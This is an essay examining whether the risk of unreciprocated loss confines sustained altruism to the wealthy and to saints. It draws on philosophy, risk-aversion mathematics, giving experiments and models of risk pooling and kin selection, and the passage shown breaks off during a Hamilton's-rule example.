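# Personal risk and the cost of altruism: why sustained giving is associated with wealth or sainthood

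## What does the argument say?

Altruism means making a sacrifice to help someone else without requiring anything in return. Most people do this now and then, but few keep it up for years when the sacrifice is large. One explanation is that each unreciprocated act exposes the helper to a loss, so only people who can take losses and carry on will keep helping. On this view, they are mostly either wealthy people or people whom others call saints.

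Suppose a warehouse worker with $700 in savings is waiting at a garage counter. The man in front of her, a stranger, must pay $400 before closing time to collect the van he works from, and he asks her to cover it. He may pay her back, but he doesn't promise to and she doesn't insist. If the next few months go normally, she rebuilds her savings and it has cost her $400. But if her employer cuts her hours next week, her remaining $300 won't cover a rent shortfall that $700 would have covered. She would then owe fees and might lose her flat. A customer with $70,000 in the bank would give up the same $400 but take on almost none of that additional risk.

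### The terms

The French philosopher Auguste Comte coined the word "altruism" in the nineteenth century as the opposite of egoism, and he wanted living for others to become a principle of social life. Different disciplines have since used the word for different things. Povey (2014), in *The Limits to Altruism*, separates how an act looks from the motive behind it. To a biologist, an act is altruistic if it raises other organisms' chances of reproducing at the expense of the actor's own. Someone who helps in order to escape a feeling of guilt may pass that test and still count as an egoist in psychology. Economists mostly leave the inner reasons alone. In the model that Povey adopts, a person maximises a weighted sum of their own economic well-being, which economists call felicity, and the felicity of others. With one helper and one recipient, this comes to

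U = F(self) + w × F(other)

where w is the weight that the helper puts on the other person. The helper pays whenever w times the recipient's gain is larger than the helper's own loss. If getting the van back is worth five times as much to its owner as $400 is to the warehouse worker, she pays as long as w is above one fifth.

The risk argument depends on the act, not the motive, because the money leaves the giver's account whatever her reason for paying. Motive matters to whether she will give again, which is a question about benevolence, a lasting disposition to act for the good of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* makes the same distinction between beneficent actions and the character trait of benevolence. Someone can do one generous thing on a whim without being benevolent, and a thoroughly benevolent person with no money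 or time may do rather little. So even if sustained altruism is rare, benevolence may not be.

A helper can benefit directly or indirectly. The return is direct if the van's owner repays the $400. It is indirect if the garage owner, whom the worker did not help, sees what happened and later offers her a cheap repair. The biologist Robert Trivers based his theory of reciprocal altruism on direct returns. He argued that helping can persist among self-interested animals, including people, when the one who receives help may later return it. This requires the two to meet again, and strangers at a garage counter probably won't.

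Praise is also an indirect return. According to Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, the satirist Bernard Mandeville held that a man who seems to sacrifice his interest expects applause, and that his pleasure in it outweighs what he gave up. If Mandeville were right, nobody would ever knowingly give up more than they gained by helping. Smith rejected this view, arguing that wanting to deserve esteem is different from vanity. He also observed that people who do good and hope for recognition depend on a public that may be ignorant or unjust. Praise is therefore an uncertain return, and it does not cover living expenses. Smith thought that only a person content to deserve approval without receiving it is safe from such disappointments, and that people seldom have that much firmness.

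Personal risk is the chance that helping leaves the helper worse off by an amount nobody knows in advance. A standing order of $20 a month to a charity is a certain cost rather than a risk, and a donor can plan around it. Guaranteeing a stranger's loan is a risk, since the guarantor may end up paying nothing or the whole sum. The $400 at the garage is a mixture of the two, because the payment is fixed but the consequences depend on what else goes wrong. Most people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average outcome. For example, they would rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Ruin is the extreme case, a loss so large that the person cannot recover or continue.

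### The argument in steps

1. Help that comes with no agreed repayment may bring the helper no return, direct or indirect.
2. Each new act of help repeats the exposure to loss.
3. An actor who cannot absorb the losses eventually stops helping or comes to ruin.
4. Most actors cannot absorb the losses. The exceptions are the wealthy, who have reserves, and people who give their own losses little weight.
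5. Therefore sustained altruism is rare, and those who practise it are mostly wealthy people or saints.

The opening premise is modest because it claims only what "may" happen. The argument depends more on repetition. Giving a stranger $400 once probably does the warehouse worker no lasting harm. But if she keeps giving to strangers, and her wages do not replenish her savings between payments, she will eventually face a bad month with nothing in reserve.

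The third premise allows for stopping as well as ruin because a giver can see ruin coming. Since sensible people stop early, a shortage of bankrupt altruists is not evidence against the argument. But early stopping makes the argument harder to check, because someone who stopped out of prudence looks much like someone who lost interest.

Whether most people can absorb the losses depends on how big the losses are. Nearly anyone in steady work can give away $5 a month for life. Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is morally good but goes beyond what duty requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several undemanding examples, such as anonymous gifts, unpaid public service and forgiving another person's costly mistake. Many people who are neither wealthy nor saintly do such things regularly. The conclusion is plausible only for help that is large relative to the losses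 the helper can absorb, given their savings, their income and the support they could get from others.

Both exceptions in the fourth premise are also weaker than they seem. In the economists' formula, giving one's own losses little weight amounts to having a high w. A high w makes a person willing to pay again, but it doesn't replace the money already spent. A saint with $700 who helps every stranger who asks will run out sooner than a neighbour who helps once. If saints do keep going, something else must be sustaining them, such as a way of helping that uses little money, or a community that feeds them. Wealthy people can afford to give repeatedly, but their reserves don't make them want to, and a rich person whose w is near zero won't pay for anyone's van. The premises therefore establish only that sustained, costly altruism requires some way of absorbing losses. To conclude that most of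 those who practise it are wealthy or saints, one must also assume that the wealthy are reasonably willing to give and that people of ordinary means find no other protection against loss.

The word "saint" is also a problem. It ordinarily means a person, religious or not, who keeps helping others at great personal sacrifice. By that definition, anyone of modest means who keeps giving such help is a saint, so no counterexample is possible. The claim becomes testable only if there is independent evidence that these people discount their own losses, such as how they treat risks to themselves when nobody needs their help.

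The argument refers to "actors" because it may also apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and may hold a budget or other resources. An agent that spends its budget on others without repayment could run out and fail at its own task, or lose its place to agents that keep their resources.

### Three ways to read it

People who find the argument convincing may be agreeing with different claims, and evidence that refutes one may not count against another.

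On the strongest reading, risk makes sustained altruism impossible for anyone who is neither wealthy nor a saint. A modest number of clear cases would be enough to refute this: people with ordinary incomes and an ordinary concern for their own safety who made unrepaid sacrifices to help others for years. A general finding that people are altruistic would not refute it, because the claim is about help that is sustained and requires sacrifice. Povey, surveying the empirical research, concludes that altruism is a highly prevalent motive in human social behaviour but an imperfect one, because people do not weigh everyone's welfare equally. That is compatible with very few people making large sacrifices year after year.

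On a weaker reading, risk is one of the burdens of helping, so people help less than they would if helping were safe, though some still help a good deal. One could test this by removing the risk while keeping the expected loss the same, for example by insuring helpers against the worst outcome at a fair premium. If they then helped no more than before, that would count against this reading. It would be stronger evidence against it if people in danger or with unstable incomes helped more than comparable people who are secure, and the insecurity itself seemed to be the reason.

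The remaining possibility is that risk acts as a filter. Many people start helping, from all levels of wealth, but those who cannot absorb the losses then quit, so the ones still helping after ten years have unusual reserves or unusual indifference to loss. Testing this requires following the same people over time, because a survey taken at a single moment shows very little about who drops out. If helpers with savings quit as often as helpers without, or if people quit for reasons unconnected with any loss, such as boredom, a house move or a quarrel with the organiser, the filter has little effect.

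The filter reading is the most charitable to human nature, because it allows that many people are benevolent even if few keep giving for long. It also fits the premises best, since they concern repetition and the capacity to absorb loss, not how many people want to help.

### Older versions, and a recent one

Parts of the argument are very old. In *De officiis*, a treatise on duties from the first century BC, Cicero warned that gifts of money drain their source, so each gift leaves less for the next person who asks. He added that many Romans had squandered their inheritance this way, and he thought it foolish to do what one enjoys in a way that makes it impossible to continue. He also thought that giving increases demand, because those who have received gifts come to expect them and those who have not want the same. He advised giving only within one's means. He considered the greatest privilege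 of wealth to be the chance to do good without sacrificing one's fortune, which is close to the claim that sustained giving belongs to the rich.

Cicero also gave a counterexample. Helping through personal service, by which he mainly meant a lawyer's unpaid work for clients, does not deplete the giver's resources as giving money does. The people an advocate helps become helpers in turn, and the advocate improves with practice. So the second premise, that every act repeats the exposure, fits money better than it fits skill. It is less clear how far this exception applies to people of ordinary means, because by Cicero's own account the leading men of the state had kept legal learning to themselves. They had time for unpaid work, and it brought them influence and popularity.

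Eighteen centuries later, Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that everyone has a duty to help people in need, according to one's means and without hoping for anything in return. Kant already accepts much of what the risk argument claims when he says "according to one's means". Vogt, in *Duties to Others*, finds two further limits in Kant's text. People who give until they are poor may endanger their own morality, and a maxim of promoting others' happiness at the expense of one's own "true needs" would contradict itself if everyone adopted it. Vogt points out that the first limit depends on an empirical assumption, that poverty tempts people into vice, and some people might be sure it would not tempt them.

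Kant wrote that the means of doing good come mostly from injustice in government, which favours some people and leaves others in need of their help. He asked whether a rich man's help then deserves to be called beneficence at all. If he was right, the association between wealth and giving partly results from how a society distributes money, and is weak evidence of who is generous.

Modern accounts of duty make a similar allowance and mention risk explicitly. According to one influential formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person must help someone who faces a serious loss if the help is necessary and likely to work, poses no significant risk, cost or burden to the helper, and brings a benefit that outweighs any remaining burden. By that test, the customer with $70,000 may well owe the stranger the $400. The warehouse worker does not, so if she pays anyway, her act is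 supererogatory, meaning that it goes beyond duty. Peter Singer first argued for giving until further gifts would cause the giver as much suffering as they relieve. He later proposed giving a share of income, such as 10 per cent, as a standard that would not make people miserable or turn them into saints. Under a percentage standard, the amount owed falls when income falls, which protects the giver in a way that an open-ended duty to meet need does not.

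A 2026 essay on an online forum describes altruism from the giver's side. Someone gives clothes to those who need them more, gives money to strangers, spends time on other people's problems, and does so again whenever they have new resources. If nothing replenishes what they give, they end up with less money, time and health, and eventually need help too. The essay proposes "mutual altruism", a system of indirect returns: A helps B, B helps C, C helps D, and at some point E helps A, who never did anything for E. Unlike Trivers's theory, which requires the same two individuals to trade places, mutual altruism requires only that help keeps circulating and that enough of it reaches those who gave, for example through reputation or shared funds. The essay concedes that paying a set price for each kind act would lead people to manufacture occasions for kindness, and it leaves open how to verify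 that real help took place.

The essay stresses depletion more than risk, as Cicero did. The giver it describes steadily runs out of money and could predict roughly when it will be gone, so never giving away more than comes in would solve the problem. Risk is harder to avoid. The warehouse worker could follow that rule every month, keep her savings steady on average, and still lose her flat because a gift and a cut in her hours happened to fall in the same week.

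## Why does risk raise the price of helping?

The average loss is a poor measure of the warehouse worker's danger because it gives a dollar lost in a good week the same weight as a dollar lost in a bad week, when she needs it for rent. An uncertain loss therefore hurts her more than losing the average amount for certain, and economists have a standard way to calculate how much more.

### Why the last dollars matter most

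The method goes back to 1738, when the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* that a poor man generally gets more utility from a given gain than a rich man does. He allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, and so values that sum more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli considered such cases extremely rare, but rent has a similar effect on a small scale, since a few hundred dollars matter far more to someone who needs them to keep her home.

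If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, a graph of utility against wealth rises but gradually flattens, a shape economists call concave. Losing $100 then takes away more utility than winning $100 adds, so a person who wants the highest average utility will turn down an even bet. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount of wealth she would like as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the average outcome minus the certainty equivalent, which is the most she would pay to swap the gamble for its average.

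The textbook chapter *Risk Aversion* derives a useful approximation. Let μ be the average outcome, σ² the variance, CE the certainty equivalent and u the utility function. Near μ, one can replace the curve with a straight line to find the utility of CE, and with a parabola to find the average utility of the gamble. Setting the two equal gives

u(μ) + u′(μ)(CE − μ) ≈ u(μ) + ½u″(μ)σ²

The parabola's linear term has dropped out because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging gives

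μ − CE ≈ ½σ² × A, where A = −u″(μ)/u′(μ)

The risk premium is about half the variance of the gamble times absolute risk aversion, A, which measures how sharply the utility curve bends relative to its slope. If utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, a common choice, A is 1 divided by wealth, so someone with twice the wealth has about half the premium for the same gamble. The approximation is reliable only when the variance is small.

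### A worked example

Suppose a cook pays the $500 deposit on a room for someone leaving a shelter and guarantees $1,500 of the rent. If one in twenty such tenants defaults, leaving the cook to pay the full $1,500, helping costs an average of $500 + 0.05 × $1,500 = $575.

The cook has $2,050 and logarithmic utility. She will have $1,550 if the tenant pays and $50 if he doesn't, so her average utility is

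0.95 × ln 1,550 + 0.05 × ln 50 = 0.95 × 7.3460 + 0.05 × 3.9120 = 7.1743

A utility of 7.1743 corresponds to wealth of e^7.1743, or about $1,305. For her, helping is therefore as bad as a sure loss of about $745 from her $2,050. For a helper with $205,000, it is as bad as a sure loss of $575.26.

| | Helper with $2,050 | Helper with $205,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wealth if the tenant pays | $1,550 | $204,500 |
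| Wealth if the tenant defaults | $50 | $203,000 |
| Certainty equivalent | $1,305 | $204,425 |
| Equivalent sure loss | $745 | $575 |
| Risk premium, exact | $170 | $0.26 |
| Risk premium, by the approximation | $36 | $0.26 |

The approximation works for the rich helper but fails badly for the cook. The variance of her loss is 0.05 × 0.95 × 1,500², or 106,875, and half of that divided by her average remaining wealth of $1,475 is only $36. This is too low because a $1,500 loss is large for her, and the variance is the same whether the loss leaves her with $50 or $50,000.

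The cook's price rises steeply as the amount a default would leave her with approaches zero. If she had guaranteed $1,549 instead of $1,500, a default would leave her with $1. The average cost would rise by only $2.45, but the equivalent sure loss would jump to about $976. At $1,550 a default would leave her with nothing, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, she would refuse however unlikely the default. This is a weakness of logarithmic utility, because real people do accept tiny chances of destitution, and most have more to fall back on than their own bank balance, which is all the formula counts. If relatives would cover her for up to $20,000 and she counted that as her own money, her equivalent sure loss would fall to $578. So capacity to absorb loss, which includes outside support, matters more here than savings.

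### How much of this is risk, and how much is poverty?

Wealth reduces the sacrifice involved in helping because each dollar lost matters less and the risk premium shrinks. To separate these two effects in the example, suppose an insurer took over the guarantee for a fair premium of $75, so that helping cost exactly $575 with no risk. The cook's utility would then fall by 0.329, about 117 times the rich helper's loss of 0.0028. Without the insurance, the cook's loss rises by 37 per cent to 0.451, while the rich helper's barely changes.

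Most of the gap between them therefore comes from having less money and would remain without any risk. This weakens the argument that risk is what keeps ordinary people from helping. The argument is stronger when the possible loss is close to ruinous, as with the $1,549 guarantee, where risk nearly doubles the cook's utility cost.

The cook and the rich helper also differ in w, the weight that a helper must put on the recipient before she will pay. Suppose the room is worth 1 unit of utility to the tenant, about what he would get from multiplying his wealth by 2.7. The cook will then help only if w is above 0.45, while 0.003 is enough for the rich helper. Good evidence supports the assumption that a given risk matters less to richer people. *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population* (Bacon, Conte and Moffatt) cites field and laboratory studies in which people became more willing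 to take risks as their wealth rose.

### Helping twenty times

If the cook makes the same commitment to twenty tenants, one after another, the chance that none defaults is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. So there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one default, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. These figures assume independent defaults, but in a recession several tenants might default together, perhaps in the same month that the cook's hours are cut.

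Helping repeatedly is easier for a rich person. Twenty commitments together cost $11,500 on average, with a standard deviation of about $1,460, so someone with $205,000 can budget about $11,500 and expect to be close. She can keep helping long enough for good and bad outcomes to even out, whereas the cook may run out of money after two defaults.

For the cook's reserves to hold steady, she must save at least as much between commitments, after living costs, as the average commitment takes from her:

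savings per round ≥ 500 + 0.05 × 1,500 = 575

This keeps her reserves steady only on average. If she saves exactly $575 per round, she gains $75 in a good round and loses $1,425 in a bad one, so she needs nineteen good rounds to make up for one default. Two defaults take $2,850 out of her reserves, which is more than she has unless at least eleven good rounds come first. If she only breaks even on average and never stops, she is certain to run out eventually, however much she starts with, although large reserves could postpone this beyond her lifetime.

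To have a chance of carrying on indefinitely, she needs a surplus as well as a cushion. Suppose she saves $600 per round, $25 more than the average cost. A standard bound from insurance mathematics then limits the chance that she ever runs out to about 45 per cent if she starts with $2,050, and to about 2 per cent if she starts with $10,000, which is well short of what most people would call wealth.

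She could also pause after a default. If it costs her $1,500, she can save that back in three rounds and then start helping again. With about one default in every twenty commitments, she would miss only a few chances to help. She might still be unlucky in the weeks when she has only $50 left, but a cautious person with a steady surplus can keep this up for years. Someone who can't absorb the losses therefore has an alternative to quitting or being ruined, as long as she has a surplus to rebuild with.

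### When the helper's own income is uncertain

So far the cook's wages have been certain. If they are uncertain, she also faces background risk, which makes the guarantee less attractive in most economic models. In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, Gollier and Pratt (1996) call a person "risk vulnerable" if adding an unfair background risk, meaning one that brings no gain on average, makes her more averse to every other independent risk. Equivalently, such a background risk never makes an undesirable gamble desirable to her.

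People with logarithmic utility are risk vulnerable. This example uses a helper with $3,000 because the cook, with $2,050, has almost no room for further losses. If the helper's wages are steady, she treats the commitment to the tenant as a sure loss of $612. If her pay over the coming months is instead equally likely to be $900 above or below what she expects, her average income is the same, but she treats the commitment as a sure loss of $674. The risk premium rises from $37 to $99. So two equally kind people with the same savings may respond differently to the same request if one has a secure income and the other doesn't.

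The prediction changes when the recipient also faces risk. In *The impact of background risk on altruistic giving*, Beaud, Sun and Willinger (2025) analysed the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. They assumed a giver who is risk vulnerable and purely altruistic, meaning that the giver cares about the recipient's welfare rather than the pleasure of giving. They proved that when both people face an unfair background risk, the best gift moves closer to an equal split. This holds whether the giver judges fairness by people's chances beforehand or by the results afterwards.

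An example with logarithmic utility shows why. A pure altruist with w = ¼ who has $100 to divide will give $20. Suppose each person then faces a coin toss to win or lose $15. The recipient could end up with only $5, while the giver, with $80, is in little danger, so the best gift rises to about $26. If only the giver faces the coin toss, the best gift falls slightly, to about $19.40. A shared risk reduces the gift if the giver would otherwise have given more than half.

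Insecurity therefore discourages helping when only the helper faces it, as with one worker's unreliable shifts, but may encourage helping when the recipient faces it too, as when a plant closure threatens a whole town. People in shared danger may also help because they expect to need help themselves, which is separate from the reason in this theorem.

Evidence on background risk and helping is thin, and some of it conflicts with the simple argument. *The effect of changes in background uncertainty on pro-sociality and risk taking*, by Hargreaves Heap, Manifold and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants cooperated more when they faced the prospect of a negative income shock and less when they faced the prospect of a positive one. More variance around the same average income had no effect, although risk vulnerability predicts that it should make people more cautious. But the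 participants were playing public good and trust games, where players who put money in can get money back from the others, so this is weak evidence about help without repayment.

Kabir, Melkonyan and Price (2025), in *How Does Uncertainty about Tomorrow Impact Generosity Today?*, registered a more direct test. They planned to have 300 to 350 participants divide money between themselves and a charity without knowing whether they would have $20 or $40. Their main model predicts that people give less as the $20 becomes more likely. In a rival model, people act as if generosity improved their luck, and some give more. The researchers planned to finish by December 2025 but have posted no results. Making the $20 more likely also lowers the average endowment, so a fall in giving alone would not show whether the cause was uncertainty or having less.

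### Giving under risk in the laboratory

Freundt and Lange (2017), in *On the determinants of giving under risk*, came closest to testing the central claim that people help less when helping puts them at risk. They recruited 282 students in Hamburg and gave half of them 100 tokens each to share with a partner. In the ordinary version, giving 20 tokens left the giver with 80. When the giver bore the risk, the partner still received 20 tokens for certain, but the giver had an 80 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 20 per cent chance of keeping nothing. The average cost was the same. In another version, the recipient bore the risk. The students also chose among lotteries for themselves, and Freundt and Lange used these choices to separate risk-averse givers from the rest.

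| Who bears the risk | Average gift, all 141 givers | 111 risk-averse givers | 30 other givers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 22.5 | 24.8 | 13.8 |
| Recipient | 19.6 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| Giver | 15.1 | 15.2 | 14.9 |

Risk to the giver cut the average gift by a third, and the share of people who gave anything fell from 72 to 56 per cent. The whole decline came from risk-averse givers, as the theory predicts. If utility is the square root of the tokens kept, giving away the first token lowers utility by about 0.05 units in the ordinary game and by 0.1, twice as much, in the risky one. When Freundt and Lange let students choose between a safe and a risky way of giving, the average total gift recovered to 24.3 tokens, about two-thirds of it given the safe way, so risk was most of what deterred students from giving.

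The table gives less support to the idea that sustained givers are people who don't mind risk. People who were not risk-averse gave the least when giving was safe, and about as much as everyone else when it was dangerous. Indifference to loss kept their gifts steady without making them generous. If saints differ from other people, they must differ in more than their attitude to risk.

Cettolin, Riedl and Tran (2016), in *Giving in the Face of Risk*, got a different result. Their participants worked in pairs, each earning up to €8 by moving sliders into position on a screen, and one member of each pair then divided the joint earnings. In one experiment the recipient's share was risky, and in another the giver's was. The mildest gamble multiplied the risky share by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, and the most extreme gave a one-in-five chance of five times the share and otherwise nothing.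 People gave less when the recipient's share was riskier, especially when the risk was large, but more risk to the giver's share had no effect on average. Givers who were more risk-averse did give less when their own share was risky, which Cettolin and colleagues interpret as compensating themselves for the risk. But this link between risk aversion and smaller gifts held whatever the size of the risk, which fits that interpretation poorly.

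The two experiments put the giver at risk in different ways. In the Hamburg experiment, each token given away raised the giver's chance of losing everything by one percentage point. In the experiment by Cettolin and colleagues, the money givers kept was risky whatever they did, and each euro they gave away left a euro less in the gamble. For a giver with logarithmic utility who keeps an amount K, the mildest of these gambles shouldn't change the best gift, because the utility of 1.5 times K is ln 1.5 + ln K, and the constant doesn't affect the choice of K. Their null result is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that people avoid help that creates a risk. It does suggest that uncertain earnings alone need not make people less generous. In a bachelor's thesis, *Giving in Unilaterally Risky Dictator Games*, Kovatsch even found that gifts rose with the risk to the giver, though a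 single student project is weak evidence.

None of these experiments tests the part of the argument about wealth, because the stakes were too small. Someone with $2,050 and logarithmic utility would pay only about two cents to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10. If students avoid gambles of that size, it can't be because they are worried about paying rent. They may just dislike losing, and a rich person may dislike it as much as they do.

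### Risk as an excuse

People may also give less under risk because it gives them an acceptable excuse to keep the money. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, designed an experiment to separate this motive from ordinary risk aversion. For each of 100 undergraduates, she first found the donation to the American Red Cross that the student valued as much as receiving $10. The students then valued some lotteries that could pay them the $10 and others that could pay the Red Cross the matching donation. They compared the charity lotteries sometimes with a guaranteed donation, which gave them no selfish reason to undervalue the lottery, and sometimes with money for themselves.

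When participants' own money was not involved, a 5 per cent chance that the charity would get nothing made them value the donation 8 per cent less. When the alternative was cash for themselves, the same risk made them value it 32 per cent less, so a donation they had considered as good as $10 for themselves was now worth about $6.80 to them. Of the 32 points, 5 reflect the lower average donation and 3 reflect ordinary risk aversion. The other 24 appeared only when participants could gain by valuing the donation less.

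Participants also became more tolerant of risk to their own payoff when the alternative was a certain donation. They discounted a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of paying them nothing by about 50 per cent when the alternative was cash for themselves, but by only 40 per cent when it was money for the charity. People who are really deterred by personal risk should not accept more of it because the alternative is a donation.

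The effect is probably smaller than Exley's figures suggest. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated the study in Pittsburgh with a local children's hospital as the charity. On average across all probabilities, participants marked down charity lotteries by an extra 4.7 percentage points, compared with 9.8 in the original. Their extra tolerance for their own risk was 2.1 points, compared with 5.3, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

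Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, found nearly the reverse. Participants in their experiment used uncertainty as an excuse more when it concerned their own payoffs than when it concerned the charity's. Vague odds were no better an excuse than known ones. The researchers mention living kidney donors as a real case of uncertain cost. In one study, more than half of donors lost under $1,000, while a third lost over $5,000. However, participants in this kind of experiment give up a lottery ticket, which is a milder loss than an open-ended bill.

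Most of this work concerns gains, whereas the cook is worried about a loss. In *Morality Meets Risk*, Dong and Zheng (2025) had participants value risky gains and losses for themselves and a partner, and found that people used risk to excuse selfish choices in both cases. They explain this behaviour through self-image. People who keep the money would rather think of themselves as cautious than as caring less about others. If that is right, asking people why they stopped helping will overstate the role of risk, because some will sincerely but mistakenly believe it was their reason.

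## When does risk make people help more?

So far the cook and the warehouse worker have faced their risks alone. But people who can't afford a bad month have a reason to help each other that a rich person lacks, since each may later need the other's help. *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* lists four ways to manage risk: absorb the losses, avoid risky activities, make losses smaller or rarer, and transfer some of the risk to others. The argument that only wealthy people and saints keep helping covers only the first. If people can also transfer risk by sharing, exposure to risk may lead them to help more, and those with the smallest reserves may have the most to gain.

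### Why a pair does better than two individuals

Peters and Adamou (2022), in *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle*, calculated the gain from sharing when resources grow or shrink by a random percentage, as a herd or a stock of seed grain roughly does. Suppose a farmer starts with grain worth $10,000, which each year is equally likely to grow by 45 per cent or shrink by 35 per cent. On average, the grain grows by 5 per cent a year. Yet one good year and one bad year, in either order, leave her with only $9,425. Since good and bad years come about equally often in the long run, she loses about 3 per cent a year. The average over thousands of such farmers still grows by 5 per cent a year, but only because a few with long runs of good years become very rich.

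In general, let μ be the average growth rate and σ its standard deviation. Over a short time dt, wealth changes by a factor of 1 + e, where e has mean μdt and variance σ²dt. Because growth compounds, the long-run rate depends on the average of ln(1 + e), which for small e is close to e − e²/2. The average of e² is about σ²dt, so a farmer on her own grows at

μ − σ²/2

If N farmers combine their grain after each harvest and divide it equally, each one's shock becomes the average of N shocks. When the shocks are independent, that average has variance σ²/N, and the rate rises to

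μ − σ²/(2N)

With μ = 5 per cent and σ = 40 per cent, the deduction from μ for risk, σ²/2, is 8 per cent, so the wealth of a farmer working alone grows at −3 per cent a year. For a pair, the deduction halves to 4 per cent, and each partner's wealth grows at +1 per cent a year. After fifty years, the median farmer working alone would have about $2,200, while each partner in the median pair would have about $16,500.

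In a year when one partner does well and the other badly, they have $14,500 and $6,500, so the lucky one gives the other $4,000. Someone who saw only that year would think it a large gift, but Peters and Adamou point out that it is one of a series of transfers from which both partners gain. The deduction of σ²/2 is also the risk premium of a person with logarithmic utility, expressed as a growth rate, so sharing lets her recover what risk costs her when she is on her own.

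The gain shrinks if bad years strike everyone at once. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' shocks, the variance of the pool is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, which gives these growth rates:

| Farmers in the pool | Independent shocks | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −3.0% | −3.0% |
| 2 | +1.0% | −1.0% |
| 5 | +3.4% | +0.2% |
| 10 | +4.2% | +0.6% |
| No limit | +5.0% | +1.0% |

With a correlation above 0.625, even an unlimited pool would shrink over time. Workers at the same failing plant therefore gain little by insuring one another.

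Peters and Adamou also assume in their basic model that members are equally skilled, start with equal resources, use no resources to organise the sharing and cannot leave. They also consider members with unequal skill. By their formula, a farmer with these numbers gains from pooling with a less able partner whose shocks are equally large, as long as the partner's average growth is above −3 per cent. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) adds that when members differ in this way, whether sharing spreads also depends on who is connected to whom.

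Unequal wealth is a bigger obstacle. Someone with $205,000 who pooled equally with the cook, who has $2,050, would drop at once to about $103,500. Her wealth would have to grow four percentage points faster for about 17 years to make up the loss. Self-interest therefore favours pooling among people of similar means, so the poor are left to pool with each other.

Leaving is also tempting. If a farmer keeps the $14,500 after a good year and nobody shares with her again, she is still better off for about eight years than if she had shared. Peters and Adamou argue that exclusion eventually makes traitors irrelevant, but someone who is old or planning to move away may not be around long enough for exclusion to outweigh the gain.

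The model also fits wage earners less well than farmers. The warehouse worker adds wages to her savings and takes rent out of them, but the savings don't multiply. Sharing with a friend would still make a ruinous month less likely, though the growth formula can't be used to calculate by how much.

### Generosity when windfalls are rare

Evans (2018), in *Pay-off scarcity causes evolution of risk-aversion and extreme altruism*, reached a more surprising result. He simulated a population playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a resource and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Each player occupies a square on a grid and inherits two traits, the share it offers and the smallest share it will accept. From time to time a player reproduces, and its offspring replaces one of the parent's four neighbours, half the time the poorest and otherwise a random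 one. Offspring start with no wealth and inherit their parent's traits with small mutations.

When Evans made the game so rare that each player proposed a division on average only once in eighty lifetimes, the average offer settled at 70 per cent of the resource, while the average player would have accepted 24 per cent. In some settings the average offer reached 75 per cent.

The explanation is a theorem about survival. Almost everyone has nothing, so anyone with any wealth at all is the richest in the neighbourhood, and having more adds no further protection. Suppose z players compete and one of them dies. Let ε be the chance that a player with a given strategy has any wealth, ε′ the same chance for its competitors, and λ the chance that a player with wealth survives among competitors who have none. To a close approximation, the player's chance of survival is

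1 − 1/z + (ε − ε′)(λ − 1 + 1/z)

A greedy offer would earn the proposer more if the other player accepted it, but it is also more likely to be refused, which would leave the proposer with nothing. Natural selection therefore removes greedy offers that others may refuse.

Offering more than is needed for acceptance, however, brings no further advantage. Neighbours tend to be relatives with similar traits, so families whose members offer less than they would accept keep refusing one another and die out. Among the remaining strategies, an offer of 90 per cent does no better or worse than one of 55 per cent, so very generous players survive too. Mutation spreads the population fairly evenly over these strategies, and their average offer is two-thirds.

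This depends on several assumptions. Payoffs must be rare compared with death, and survival must depend on who has more, with no minimum that everyone needs. Players must not compete for survival with the individuals they play against. Recipients must also be able to punish greed by refusing an offer, but a person who needs $400 for his van is unlikely to refuse. The simulated players divide a windfall, whereas the warehouse worker gives away savings. If a gift made the giver more likely to end up with nothing, the theorem would count against giving it. As a model of personal risk, the simulation supports the view that evolution favours avoiding ruin.

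### Protecting relatives in bad years

Biologists usually explain costly help between relatives by Hamilton's rule. As *The inclusive fitness controversy* states it, natural selection makes a trait more common if and only if

rb − c > 0

where c is the cost to the actor's reproduction, b the benefit to the recipient's, and r their genetic relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. *Animals shield their families from a harsh world* (2018) recalls the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that he would lay down his life for two brothers but not one. By the rule, two brothers is exactly the point at which he would break even.

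Kennedy, Higginson and colleagues (2018), in *Altruism in a volatile world*, extended the rule to environments that vary unpredictably. In their version, selection favours helping if

r(bμ + v·bσ) > cμ + v·cσ

Here bμ is the average number of offspring the recipient gains, and cμ is the average number the helper loses. The term bσ measures how much the help reduces the variation in the recipient's reproduction, and cσ measures how much it increases the variation in the helper's. The term v measures how strongly the population's average reproduction varies between good and bad years. If v and bσ are large enough, helping can spread even though it lowers the average number of offspring.

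In one of their examples, good and bad years come at random. Without helping, each animal has four offspring in a good year and one in a bad year. Helping always reduces the helper's offspring by 0.5. The recipient has 1.5 more in a bad year and 0.2 fewer in a good one, an average gain of 0.65. Because r is one half, the ordinary rule counts only half of that gain, 0.325. This is less than the 0.5 the helper loses, so the rule predicts that helping will die out.

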